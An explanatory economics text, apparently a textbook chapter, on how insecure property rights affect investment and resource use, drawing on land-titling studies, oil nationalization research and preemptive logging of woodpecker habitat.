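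Fencing can make land rights more secure where legal title alone does not keep others out. Settlers on the American Plains in the nineteenth century often had sound legal title to their farms, but other people's cattle could eat their crops, and they could not count on compensation. Wooden fences were expensive where there were few trees. Barbed wire made fencing far cheaper, and nearly everyone adopted it between 1880 and 1900. Hornbeck (2010) compared counties with little woodland, where the new wire mattered most, with counties that had more. Settlement, land improvement and land values rose faster in the counties with little woodland, as did the productivity of the crops most in need of protection from cattle.

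That last finding is the main reason to think that property rights played a part. Cheaper fencing would have helped farmers manage their own animals even if nobody had ever trespassed, but it should not have favoured the crops that cattle threaten most unless farmers were worried about other people's cattle. Hornbeck therefore attributes part of the growth to farmers' greater ability to protect their land. Cornerstones, which Goldstein and colleagues compare to barbed wire, are weaker protection because someone still has to enforce the boundary.

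The evidence from Buenos Aires is about houses. In 1981 squatters occupied land in a poor suburb. Three years later a law expropriated the legal owners, with compensation, so that the squatters could have titles. Some owners accepted the money, while others sued for more in Argentina's slow courts. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on what the former owner of its plot had decided, which had little to do with the family. This allowed Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) to compare families with and without titles, using surveys from 2003 and 2007.

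Families with titles had invested substantially more in their houses and had smaller households and better educated children. Arruñada, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Collusion as a Threat to Property Rights*, note that the titles did little for families' access to credit. Nobody can seize a child's schooling along with the house, so the link to education may be through household size or a longer planning horizon in general. (In Peru, families who no longer needed to guard their homes once they had titles worked more.) The state made the squatters secure by taking the land from someone else, so the study measures how the new holders responded and leaves out the former owners and anyone else whom the law made more nervous about owning land.

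### Averages across many reforms

Lawry, Samii and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Land Property Rights Interventions on Investment and Agricultural Productivity*, searched the literature up to 2012 and found 20 quantitative studies that met their standards. Most concerned titles or registration for individual farmers. On average, recognizing farmers' rights raised the value of output from the land by about 40%, household income or consumption by about 15%, and the chance that a farmer made a long-term investment by about five percentage points. In the two studies that measured farmers' worry about losing their land, it fell after the reform.

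They found no support for the idea that titles work by helping farmers to borrow, though few studies had tested it. This agrees with the results from Rwanda and Buenos Aires, and with Ghatak's reasons for doubting that banks will lend against a poor farmer's land. More likely, titles work because they lead farmers to expect to keep what they build.

A five-point rise in investment seems too small to produce a 40% gain, and the review concludes that the measured changes in investment and security do not fully explain it. Selection probably accounts for some of the difference, since the best farmers or the best land may have got titles first. None of the 20 studies was a randomized trial, and only those of Rwanda and Vietnam made a serious effort to allow for how people got stronger rights.

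The gains also varied by region, with large ones in Latin America and Asia and much smaller ones in sub-Saharan Africa. Farmers in the African sample were poorer, so they may have lacked the money to act on their new security. They also more often held land under customary rules that already gave them some protection. Because poverty and customary rights tended to occur together in the data, Lawry and colleagues could not tell which mattered more.

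The most recent attempt at an average is by Mannepalli, Kemboi and colleagues (2026), in *Is the relationship between agricultural performance and land tenure security uniform across the world?*. They drew on 35 studies published between 1990 and 2024 and gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The pooled effect on investment was 0.14 on a standardized scale, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.23, which is small. It differed by type of investment:

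| Investment | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soil and water conservation | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Planting | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.40 |
| Irrigation | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| Fertilizer | −0.08 | −0.23 to 0.06 |

Only the effect on conservation is clearly different from zero. This fits the theory, since the benefits of conserving soil come slowly and those of fertilizer come at once, but the method is too loose for the table to count as support. The studies are mostly observational, and Mannepalli and colleagues did not score them for quality. They combined studies of legal titles with studies of how safe farmers felt, and converted several kinds of statistic to a common scale. Real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, accounted for 76% of the variation in the investment estimates and 99% in the planting estimates, so the averages do not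 describe any particular place.

There were also signs that journals had favoured positive results on productivity and planting. The meta-analysis does not list the Benin trial among its studies, and some of its details are wrong. It gives a pooled effect on productivity of 0.32 with an interval of 0.14 to 0.42, but its method should not produce such a lopsided interval. It also lists a study of tree crops in Nicaragua as being about Costa Rica. The meta-analysis is useful mainly as evidence that results differ between places, which the earlier review had already found with stricter rules for including studies.

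### Why some titles change little

The results in Africa may be weak partly because there was less insecurity to remove. Lawry and colleagues argue that customary tenure generally gives members of a landholding family or community long-term security, and that reformers often overestimate how insecure it is. For a farmer who faces a 1% yearly risk of losing her field, project B in the earlier example is already worthwhile, so she has little to gain from a certificate that lowers the risk to zero.

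However, custom does not protect everyone equally. In Akwapim, an office holder on his lineage's land had far more secure rights than a woman farming someone else's. A village-wide average could show almost no gain from a title even if a minority gained a lot. The fallowing results from Benin fit this idea, but few of the studies in the review reported effects on women separately.

A title also changes little if nobody enforces it. Formal titles in Madagascar had little or no effect on investment, productivity or land values, and Mannepalli and colleagues describe the formal system there as weakly enforced. In Peru, some registered landowners told researchers that they did not trust the government to uphold the law, and that they feared eviction by the state more than by their neighbours. A state-issued title offers little protection against eviction by the state. For Kimura's rubber growers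 in Ghana, the threat came instead from relatives who did not regard the title as final.

Titles are also expensive. Benin's budget for land work was about $34 million for a target of 70,000 certificates, or almost $490 each. Some of that money paid for legal reform and information systems, so marking and registering a field cost less. Still, spending even a fraction of $490 per field is justified only if the benefit is considerable, and it may not be where customary land rights already work.

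Some reforms create new risks. To register land, officials must decide whose it is, and a field that several people use in different ways may be registered to only one of them. In Benin the share of parcels that households rented out fell by about a quarter. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that, before the certificates came, owners may have taken land back from tenants to show that it was theirs. If so, the programme strengthened owners' rights partly at the expense of their tenants' security.

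The outcome can be worse where registration is corrupt. In Somalia's Jubba valley, Besteman (1990) found that only government officials had been able to register land. Villagers expected outsiders to use the system to take their land, so they cleared the forested parts of their holdings to grow what they could first. In Côte d'Ivoire, Bassett (2009) described herders losing grazing land as farmers staked claims ahead of a law that the government was unable to apply because of a rebel advance. Arruñada and colleagues point out that ambiguous titles can also increase lawsuits.

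### Selling to an outsider

Arruñada and colleagues studied a different weakness in paper rights. The people who know a field's true history may collude to lie about it. For example, a villager sells land to someone from the city, then asks a neighbour to claim that the land was the neighbour's all along. If a court awards the neighbour the land, the two share the proceeds. The buyer cannot recover her money because the seller has spent or hidden it.

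Let c be the chance that the two villagers collude, and w the chance that the court believes them. The most that a buyer should pay is then

her valuation of the land × (1 − w × c).

A land register reduces w, because the court has a record of who owned the field. It also reduces c, because a fraud that is likely to fail is less tempting. Close ties between villagers raise c, since neighbours are more willing to do each other favours. With w at 50% and c at 60%, the buyer should pay 70% of what the land is worth to her. If a register cut w and c to 10% and 30%, she should pay 97%.

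To see whether city people reason this way, the researchers recruited 397 residents of Cotonou, Benin's largest city, and gave each ten coins of 50 CFA francs, worth less than a dollar in total. Participants could keep the coins or invest any number of them in a hypothetical land purchase in an unnamed village. Invested coins tripled if the purchase succeeded and were lost if it failed. The chance of failure was the share of villagers who would agree to testify falsely, according to residents of that village.

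Participants did not know this share. They knew only whether the village had a land register under the Rural Land Use Plan, and whether over 90% of its households or only half belonged to the main ethnic group. Each participant made this decision for two villages. On average they invested 7.6 coins in villages with a register and 3.9 in villages without one. Ethnic make-up mattered much less. They invested 6.1 coins in mixed villages and 5.6 in homogeneous ones. This gap was about the same with or without a register, so registration did not remove the distrust of close-knit villages.

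Participants were wary overall. A person who cared only about the average outcome would have invested all ten coins unless she expected more than two-thirds of villagers to lie. In interviews afterwards, 24% of those with an opinion thought that a formal title alone did not make an investment safe.

The experiment is good evidence about outsiders' beliefs, because each of them heard a randomly chosen description, but poor evidence about actual fraud. In the two villages with registers, villagers estimated that 40% of their neighbours would lie, compared with 30% in the two without. The investors had assumed the reverse. The difference may mean nothing, since there were only four villages and no reward for accurate answers, but it leaves open whether registers make land safer for outsiders or only make it look safer. The stakes were also tiny, and a one-off bet on a coin is very different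 from buying a field and planting it.

Outside buyers matter to Besley's third route, the right to sell, because a farmer who can sell only to her neighbours will get less for her orchard. In the experiment, a public record attracted outside money far more than a village's social make-up deterred it. That is encouraging for registration, provided the people who keep the records and judge disputes treat strangers fairly.

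## How does the threat of nationalization affect investment in mines and oil fields?

Nationalization means that a state takes over a privately owned firm or project, with or without compensation. A company that opens a mine or an oil field abroad relies on the host government to respect its rights. That government usually also controls the police, the tax office and, in many countries, the courts, so a company that loses its mine to the state may have nobody in the country to appeal to. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, working paper 1990, final version 1994) cites a count of at least 1,535 foreign firms that had to give up ownership in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. These firms held about 4% of the value of all foreign-owned business in those countries.

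Before a mine is dug, the state offers good terms to attract investors, such as low taxes and duty-free equipment. Once a company has spent the money, it can't move the mine. The state no longer has to attract that investment, and it gains by raising taxes or taking the mine. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, because the original terms go out of date as soon as the cost is sunk. (Private firms can do the same to each other, which economists call hold-up.) The state's early promise is not a credible commitment, meaning one it will still have reason to keep later. Investors can foresee this, and some stay away.

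### A mine worth taking

Suppose a mine costs 1,000 to build and then earns 200 a year, after running costs, for ten years. At 8% interest those earnings are worth 1,342 today, a net gain of 342. The company would break even on about 149 a year, so before construction it would accept a tax of up to 51 a year. After construction it can't recover the 1,000 by closing the mine, so it will keep the mine open for any income above running costs. The most the state can demand therefore rises from 51 a year to nearly 200.

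Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the state seizes the mine and pays nothing. By the earlier formula, the company multiplies the income of year n by (0.9/1.08)ⁿ. The ten years of earnings are worth about 838, so the project loses about 162. The company would need to earn about 239 a year to break even.

The company might look for a richer deposit, but a mine that earns 239 a year is also more tempting to seize. *Denying the Temptation to GRAB* (Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser, 2010) therefore assumes that the chance of seizure rises with profit. The state's gain from seizure grows in proportion to the profit, while the damage to its reputation grows more slowly. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser reason that taking $200 million scares other investors more than taking $100 million, but not twice as much. The table applies their idea to the mine, with invented figures for how fast the risk rises.

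| Yearly chance of seizure | Yearly income needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| 10%, whatever the mine earns | 239 |
| 10% at an income of 200, plus half a point for every extra 10 | 294 |
| 10% at an income of 200, plus one point for every extra 10 | No income is enough |

In the last row, the mine's value to the company peaks at only about 843, when income is about 225 a year. Above that income, each extra unit raises the risk of nationalization so much that the company expects to keep less in total.

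Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser also show that a company may turn down its best projects even when it goes on investing. Suppose the chance of seizure rises by 0.2 percentage points with each unit of profit, so that a profit of 170 carries a 34% chance. One drilling plan yields 100 for certain. Another is equally likely to yield 40 or 170, an average of 105. The company picks the first plan because it expects to keep 80 from it, but only about 74.5 from the second. This is a stylized model without data, but it gives one reason why counting investments could understate the damage from the threat of seizure.

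### How a promise can hold without a court

Investors' home governments have sometimes tried to punish seizures. In 1962 the United States Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to settle within six months. As Thomas and Worrall recount, the United States used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the fuel distribution facilities of three American oil companies. With no more aid to lose, Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the remaining facilities.

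Thomas and Worrall studied a different deterrent, the future investment that a state gives up when it seizes what is there now. In their model a company invests afresh in every period. The state can confiscate the whole output of any period, but the company then leaves for good. The state keeps its promise as long as

τ₁ + βτ₂ + β²τ₃ + … ≥ f(k),

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the payments that the company has promised it, β is the value today of one unit paid a period later, and f(k) is the output from an investment of k. The left side is what the state gets by keeping the deal, and the right side is what it gets by breaking it.

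A small example with made-up numbers helps explain why investment starts low. Suppose an investment of k produces output worth 20√k. The most profitable investment is then 100, which yields 200 and a profit of 100. Each period lasts several years, and both sides value a payoff one period later at 60% of the same payoff now. If the state gets 60 of the 100 profit every period, its stream of payments is worth 60/(1 − 0.6), or 150. It seizes the output instead, because that is worth 200. With the same 60–40 split, the company can prevent seizure only by cutting its investment to about 44. Output is then 133 and the state's payments are 53 a period. That stream is also worth 133, so the state gains nothing by seizing the output.

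Both sides can do better if the company pays little at first and more later.

| | Constant deal | Rising deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment, first period | 44 | 44 |
| Investment, later periods | 44 | 100 |
| Payment to the state, first period | 53 | 13 |
| Payment to the state, later periods | 53 | 80 |
| Present value to the state | 133 | 133 |
| Present value to the company | 89 | 106 |

The state is as well off at the start, so it has the same reason to keep the deal in the first period. In later periods it has larger payments still to come, so the company can trust it with a project more than twice the size. Total profit rises, and in this version the company keeps the gain. Thomas and Worrall show that investment in the best such contract starts below the efficient level and grows, reaching it if both sides value the future enough. The company's expected future returns fall over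 time, as Vernon observed, but here both sides have planned for the decline. Tax holidays for new investors fit the same pattern.

The argument works only if there is always another project to come. If both sides knew which period was the last, the state would seize the output then. The company would foresee this and not invest in that period, which would leave the state no reason to hold back in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the company would never invest. Thomas and Worrall had manufacturing in mind, where investment is continuous. The prospect of further investment gives little protection to a single ten-year mine with all of its cost up front and no project after it. It gives more to a company that will develop one field after another. The government must also be patient, and one that expects to lose office next year may not be.

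A company can discourage a government from seizing its project by building it in stages, so that it still has new investment to offer. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms did this, even though it was less efficient, to have something to offer when the host government put pressure on them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages. One executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

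### After the gunboats

Until the late 1960s, American, British and French companies abroad also had protection because their governments might use force on their behalf. When Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh tried to renegotiate contracts with what is now BP, the United States and Britain sent warships that curtailed Iran's oil exports, and then backed the coup that removed him in 1953. All three governments cut back sharply on such interventions in the late 1960s, and a wave of expropriations followed.

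Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, used the loss of military protection to test Thomas and Worrall's theory on 7,450 oil and gas fields that started production between 1960 and 1999. They measured how many years each field took to reach a fixed share of its lifetime production. They compared these times before and after the change, between countries with weak and strong limits on the executive, and between American, British or French companies and companies based in other rich countries. A rise in the oil price or a new drilling method would probably affect all these companies, so it should not be mistaken for an effect of losing military protection.

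In countries with weak institutions, the American, British and French companies began production about three years later than on comparable fields in countries with strong institutions, and their tax payments also started later. Companies from other rich countries showed no such change because they had always started production late, presumably for lack of a navy to rely on. After the Iranian Revolution, the United States stationed troops in some countries without invading them, and there the delays shortened and the governments' share of the profits fell.

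This is the reverse of what the simple formula for loss risk suggests, since a company that only feared losing the field would want its money sooner. Whether owners pump faster from fields that are already open is a separate question. Delaying production leaves the state less to seize today and gives it more reason to wait. Paltseva and colleagues estimate that the delays cost each country over $1 billion a year in revenue, but that governments' share of the profits rose by 20 percentage points, which left them better off. The cost figure is rough. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022), which summarizes an earlier version with fewer companies, puts it at about $120 million. The summary also reports that the delay disappeared about 20 years after a company entered a country, as the theory predicts, whereas the 2026 paper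 describes it as persistent.

The study covers only fields that opened, ran for at least 20 years and made a surplus, so it leaves out fields that companies never developed, which may account for the larger loss. Selection also affects the count of seizures. Paltseva and colleagues suggest that governments seized so few foreign firms partly because the firms had arranged their contracts to make seizure unattractive.

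### When governments nationalize

In the example above, the state is paid 80 a period and could seize 200. If the oil price rises by 25% for one period, the state could seize 250, while the company's payments are still worth only 200 to it. It will take the field unless the company pays an extra 50 that period. A temporary boom raises the amount the state can seize now but not the value of future payments, so we should expect governments to nationalize more often when prices are high.

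In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, they described an earlier version of the study, which covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs, and there were almost none in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil was cheap. A given country was also more likely to nationalize in periods when its institutions were weaker, so fixed differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, cannot explain the link with institutions.

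The cluster of nationalizations in the 1970s is hard to interpret, however, because many governments also wanted more control over their economies then, and some may have copied their neighbours. Guriev and colleagues discuss this "domino effect" in a Russian version of the paper, *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* (2008), and point out that a single world oil price would also make countries act at the same time. Nationalizations returned in the 2000s, when oil was expensive again, which supports the oil-price explanation.

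In *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) repeated the test using only countries that produced oil or gas, since other countries have no oil or gas production to seize. A one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price was associated with a 0.84 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of expropriation. More experience producing oil, which makes it easier for a state to run the fields itself, was associated with a similar increase. The effect of weak institutions depended on how they measured institutions.

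An extra 0.84 percentage points a year would cut the net gain on the mine from 342 to about 288. This threat is much smaller than the 10% in the example, but the estimate is for an average country, after companies have adapted their contracts and avoided the worst places.

### Contracts written with seizure in mind

Price booms would be less likely to lead to nationalization if the company's payments to the state rose and fell with the price, but the state's income would then be less stable. Many oil-producing countries depend on oil for most of their budget, while a large company can spread its risks around the world. The best contract for sharing risk would therefore pay the state a steady sum and leave the company to absorb the price swings. But it would also give the state its smallest share in a boom, when seizure is most profitable.

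Stroebel and van Benthem therefore expected that countries able to make credible promises would get steadier payments. They used data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie on 2,468 contracts in 38 countries in Europe, Africa and Asia, and calculated how much more the government would receive per barrel if the oil price rose permanently by one dollar. At a price of $60, the gain ranged from about 5 cents in Bulgaria to 69 cents in Libya. Among contracts with private companies, a one-standard-deviation improvement in legal limits on the government was associated with a gain about 5 cents smaller. Countries that relied more on foreign investment, and so had more to lose from driving it away, also had steadier payments.

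The effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are modest. Limits on government, foreign investment and oil experience together account for only about 6% of the variation between contracts. Norway's figure is 63 cents, higher than China's 49, even though Norway is considered less likely to seize an oil field. Stroebel and van Benthem call their results suggestive, because some unmeasured feature of a country could affect both its contracts and its foreign investment.

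Stroebel and van Benthem also found that payments rose almost in a straight line with the price in nearly every country, with Angola the only clear exception. Companies therefore keep very large profits in an extreme boom, which a steeper tax at high prices would prevent. They suggest several reasons why negotiators do not include such a tax. Governments tend to reuse the taxes they already have, very high rates encourage companies to shift profits abroad, and a company may not want to raise the subject of expropriation while trying to build a friendly relationship.

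Even a well-designed contract may not prevent every seizure. The company cannot see how much a particular government would suffer from breaking the contract. Terms generous enough to deter the government with the least to lose would overpay the others, and they would leave the country exposed to falls in the oil price. Stroebel and van Benthem show that both sides may prefer a contract that carries some risk of seizure.

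### Why some companies stay

In 2007 Venezuela demanded control of the foreign oil projects in its Orinoco basin. According to the VoxEU column, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron stayed but gave up their controlling interests. The state company's share in these projects rose from 40% to 78%.

If the mining company in the example had to give up the same proportion of its income just after building the mine, its 200 a year would fall to about 73, which is too little to justify spending 1,000 on a mine. Once the 1,000 is spent, though, ten years of that reduced income are worth about 492, so the company should stay unless it expects more than that in compensation for leaving. Shell made a similar choice in Russia in 2006, when it cut its share of the Sakhalin-2 gas project from 55% to 27.5% for a payment that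 Stroebel and van Benthem describe as well below market value. Companies that stay on these terms are protecting what is left of an old investment, so their presence is weak evidence that new investors would feel safe.

In 2025, as gold reached record prices, Mali's military government was in a dispute with the Canadian company Barrick over taxes and a new mining law. The government seized gold from Barrick's Loulo-Gounkoto mine in January, and in June a court put the mine under a state-appointed administrator. Barrick stayed, and in November it reached a settlement to regain control of the mine.

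Past seizures still discourage investment in Venezuela. In January 2026, days after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, Donald Trump urged oil executives to invest there. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that Venezuela had already seized the company's assets twice and was "uninvestable" under its existing laws. The military protection that Paltseva and colleagues studied had, in a sense, returned, but an oil field takes decades to pay off, and Woods wanted lasting legal changes before his company entered a third time.

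## Do owners use up resources faster when they may lose them?

An oil company that distrusts a government can decline to drill there, but one with wells already running must decide how fast to pump. In 1975, Ngo Van Long modeled a company that might lose its mineral deposit to the state at an unknown date. The company sells more now because what it leaves in the ground may later belong to someone else. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, describe this as the conventional wisdom since then, but add that the evidence for it is mixed.

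### When to cut a tree

Suppose an owner has a stand of pines worth 100 today. The timber gains 8% a year in value, and the bank pays 5% interest. If she waits a year she will have 108, and if she cuts now and banks the money she will have 105, so she waits. Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone takes the land. Her expected value from waiting falls to 0.95 × 108, or 102.6, which is less than 105, so she cuts now. She would do the same at any annual risk of loss above about 2.8%.

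An owner should cut a stand of trees when the growth rate of its value falls to the interest rate plus the annual risk of loss. Trees grow more slowly in percentage terms as they age, so this risk brings forward a harvest that would have happened anyway. If a stand's value rises with the square of its age, for example, that value grows by about 8% a year at age 25 and 5% at age 40.

| Yearly loss risk | Age at which she cuts | Value of the timber, compared with a secure owner's |
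| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 | 100% |
| 2% | 29 | 51% |
| 5% | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 13 | 11% |

If she also plans to replant, she will cut about a fifth sooner in every row, because a standing tree delays the next one.

A mineral does not grow, so the main reason to leave it in the ground is that its price may rise. If extraction costs nothing and nobody fears losing their deposit, owners are content to wait when the price rises at the interest rate, r. If they all face a loss risk of h, the price must rise at r + h to make waiting worthwhile. Sales must then start high and fall quickly. When buyers cut their purchases by ε% for each 1% rise in price, the owners sell this share of their remaining stock each year:

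ε × (r + h).

With ε at 2 and r at 5%, secure owners sell 10% of what remains each year and use up half the deposit in about seven years. Owners who face a 5% risk of loss sell 20% of what remains each year and use up half in about three and a half years.

### Extraction that needs equipment

Cutting a tree takes a saw and a few days' work, but extracting oil requires wells, pumps and pipelines that take years to pay for themselves. The risk of losing this equipment discourages owners from buying it.

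With a 10% risk of loss each year, the mine in the earlier example was no longer worth building. The risk of loss can also make an extra oil well not worth drilling, so the oil it would have drawn stays in the ground for longer. The owner may still pump from her existing wells as fast as she can.

Bohn and Deacon put both forces into one model. If Z is the year's output, R the known reserves and K the equipment, the cost of pumping one barrel is proportional to

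(Z/R)^β / (K/R)^υ, with β greater than υ.

Pumping a larger share of the reserves each year makes each barrel more expensive to extract, and having more equipment makes it cheaper. When the risk of losing the oil rises, owners at first pump faster with the equipment they have. They also buy less new equipment, which raises costs and tends to slow output in later years. Long-run extraction could be faster or slower overall, and in the model it is slower only if extraction depends heavily on equipment. The effect on exploration is also uncertain in theory, because the risk lowers the value of oil already found but also lowers the value of waiting to look for more.

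Forests, by contrast, should be cut faster when people may lose them, because clearing land for crops or gathering firewood takes little equipment, so the risk of loss gives people little reason to hold back.

### Oil and forests compared across countries

To test these predictions, Bohn and Deacon used political data to build a measure of how secure owners were in each country. They classified each country in each year as one of six types of regime, such as parliamentary democracy, military dictatorship or monarchy, and recorded revolutions, political assassinations, purges, guerrilla warfare and major constitutional changes. Using 3,225 observations, they estimated how well these features predicted the share of national output that went into investment, after allowing for output per worker, schooling, openness to trade and some other influences.

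Investment as a share of output was 8.5 percentage points higher in a parliamentary democracy than in a monarchy with similar economic conditions, a difference of about half the average investment rate of 16%. Each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution was associated with 0.14 points less investment. Bohn and Deacon calculated a country's security score by multiplying each political feature by its estimated effect and adding the results. They based the score on ordinary investment because theory clearly predicts that insecurity reduces it, which let them settle the method before looking at oil or forests.

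The score measures how favourable a country's politics is to investment. Fear of losing property is probably a large part of that, but not all of it. Countries with more purges, for example, invested more. Bohn and Deacon suspected that the purges reflected some other difference between Latin American and African countries.

They then compared the score with drilling, oil output and forest area. One standard deviation of the score equals 4.3 points of investment.

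| Outcome | Observations | Difference that goes with one standard deviation more security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wells drilled per year | 643 | 46% |
| Oil output relative to known reserves | 687 | 25% |
| Change in forest area, 1980 to 1985 | 71 countries | 2.3 percentage points |

Countries with more secure ownership drilled more, pumped oil faster and lost less forest. The difference in forest loss was about half the average change over the five years. If these estimates are right, making ownership more secure in poor countries would help preserve their forests but also speed up the use of their oil, which Bohn and Deacon call a mixed blessing for carbon emissions.

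A serious weakness of the oil estimates is that the security score varies a lot between countries but little within any one country over time. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself, using country fixed effects, the links with drilling and output were no longer distinguishable from zero. The 46% and 25% therefore come from comparing places such as West Germany and Iraq, which differ in much besides politics. Bohn and Deacon controlled for the depth and heaviness of the oil, the price and the geology, but other differences probably remain. Controlling for membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, in every year rather than only in the years when it tried to restrict output also cut the estimated effect on output by almost half.

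They also looked at 25 countries one at a time, and seven showed a clear relationship between risk and output. Owners pumped more slowly when risk rose in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, but faster in Iran, Iraq and Oman. These three had very low security scores that changed a lot, so short-run rushes to sell may have dominated there. With 25 tests, one or two clear results would be likely by chance, and each country had few observations.

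Another result suggests that both forces are real. When Bohn and Deacon let each political feature affect oil output separately, democracies pumped quickly, as before, but so did countries with more assassinations, guerrilla warfare and constitutional changes away from democracy. They suggest that the type of regime indicates how safe the pumps are, while violence and upheaval indicate that owners may soon lose the oil itself. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and accept that others are possible.

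The forest estimate held up when Bohn and Deacon allowed for differences between continents. But it halved, and was no longer clearly different from zero, when they used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases. The data also cover only one five-year change in each country, so they could not compare the same country across different periods. In the version published in 2000, they conclude that ownership risk slows the use of resources "in some circumstances".

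### Why a threat can make everyone hold back

Equipment is one reason insecure owners may extract slowly. The oil companies that Paltseva and colleagues studied had another: delaying production gives the state more reason to put off expropriating them. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini model a third possible reason, which applies when several firms share a resource, such as an oil reservoir under their land. The firms know that the state may expel some of them, but not which ones. A higher risk of expulsion can then lead all of them to extract less.

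Suppose four firms pump from one reservoir, and each expects to get a quarter of whatever oil is left next year. Now the state plans to expel two of them at random. Each firm has a half chance of staying, and if it stays it will get half the oil, so its expected share is still a quarter. But two firms compete less fiercely than four, so the remaining oil will probably be worth more in total. Each firm therefore has more reason to leave oil in the ground than it had before the threat. If the state named the two firms in advance, those two would pump as fast as they could, and if it planned to expel all four, they all would.

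In Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini's model, whether extraction falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. The model could explain Bohn and Deacon's mixed results, but it does not show that this is what caused them. It also assumes a shared resource, while many of the fields in the data belonged to a single operator or a state company.

Rodriguez Acosta (2018), in *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation*, reached a related conclusion using a model in which the owner must build the capacity to extract and the risk of seizure is not fixed in advance. When property rights are fairly strong but imperfect, the owner builds too little capacity and extracts more slowly than is best for society, but when they are weak, the owner builds too much and extracts too fast. The effect of insecurity could therefore reverse as insecurity gets worse, and a single average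 for all countries would hide this. Iran, Iraq and Oman fit the pattern, since they were among the least secure countries in Bohn and Deacon's data, but three countries are a weak test.

### Logging before the woodpeckers arrive

American forest owners provide a cleaner case, because the threat differs between neighbouring properties and cutting trees needs little new investment. The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird that nests in old pines in the southeastern United States. Under the Endangered Species Act, an owner whose land has the birds may not damage their habitat, which usually means she may not cut the trees, while the owner of an identical forest without the birds may cut as she likes. An owner keeps her land if woodpeckers arrive, but she can lose most of the income from it.

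Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied how North Carolina owners responded. Guidelines issued in 1985 required an owner to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony of birds. Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. In their model, an owner does best to cut early when

γ × δ × (B − A) > C,

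where γ is the chance that woodpeckers will move in, δ the chance that the government will notice, B the value of the timber, A what the land could still earn under the restrictions (from quail hunting, for example), and C the cost of cutting too soon. If the timber is worth $100,000, the restricted land $20,000, and the chance of being caught by the rules 10%, she should cut early if doing so costs her less than $8,000.

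The cost is often small, because owners who grow southern pine only for timber would cut it at 30 to 35 years anyway. Woodpeckers prefer to nest in trees over 70 years old, though they sometimes use trees of 40. So the owners with the most to lose from the birds were those who let their pines grow old because they enjoyed the forest or hunted in it.

Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots, taken in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut the trees on 385 of them between the surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot and allowed for the age, species and value of the trees, the productivity of the site and the type of owner. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being harvested over the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles. The chance was 50.9% if there were 171 colonies, which was typical of the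 area where the birds were most common. Similar stands were harvested about 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier when there were many colonies nearby than when there were few.

This average probably comes from a few owners making large changes. If one owner in ten switched from cutting at 70 years to cutting at 40, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who was restricted on part of his estate, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40 on the rest. Lueck and Michael estimate that early logging in the state removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of pine old enough for woodpeckers, which could have supported 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

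The effects are modest and not very precise. The number of colonies within five miles had no clear effect, though one might expect it to matter most. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already restricted, so their owners could not cut. Land near woodpeckers may also differ from other land in ways the survey did not measure.

Other studies of the same species had similar results. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut timber, and more likely to clear the whole stand when they did. *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl, 2015) estimated that North Carolina owners were 25% more likely to harvest mature pines when woodpeckers were nearby.

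If fear of the rules drove the logging, the logging should have slowed when the government relaxed them. From 1992 officials began to demand less land per colony, and in 1995 they introduced "safe harbor" agreements. An owner who signed one promised to protect the birds already on her land, and the government promised not to add restrictions if more arrived. In a draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early logging in a survey of 530 landowners covering the mid-1990s. This fits their explanation, but the second survey covered different owners and recorded less about their timber, so comparing the two surveys is not a clean before-and-after test. Byl found that the safe-harbor programme had only a modest effect on habitat loss.

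The follow-up also covered national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where protecting another endangered bird, the northern spotted owl, led to limits on logging. The timber harvest there fell. Logging companies had bought timber from these forests for generations but did not control when it could be cut, so they could not rush to cut it before the rules applied. People who may lose a resource can use it up early only if they control when it is used.

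### Fish that someone else will catch

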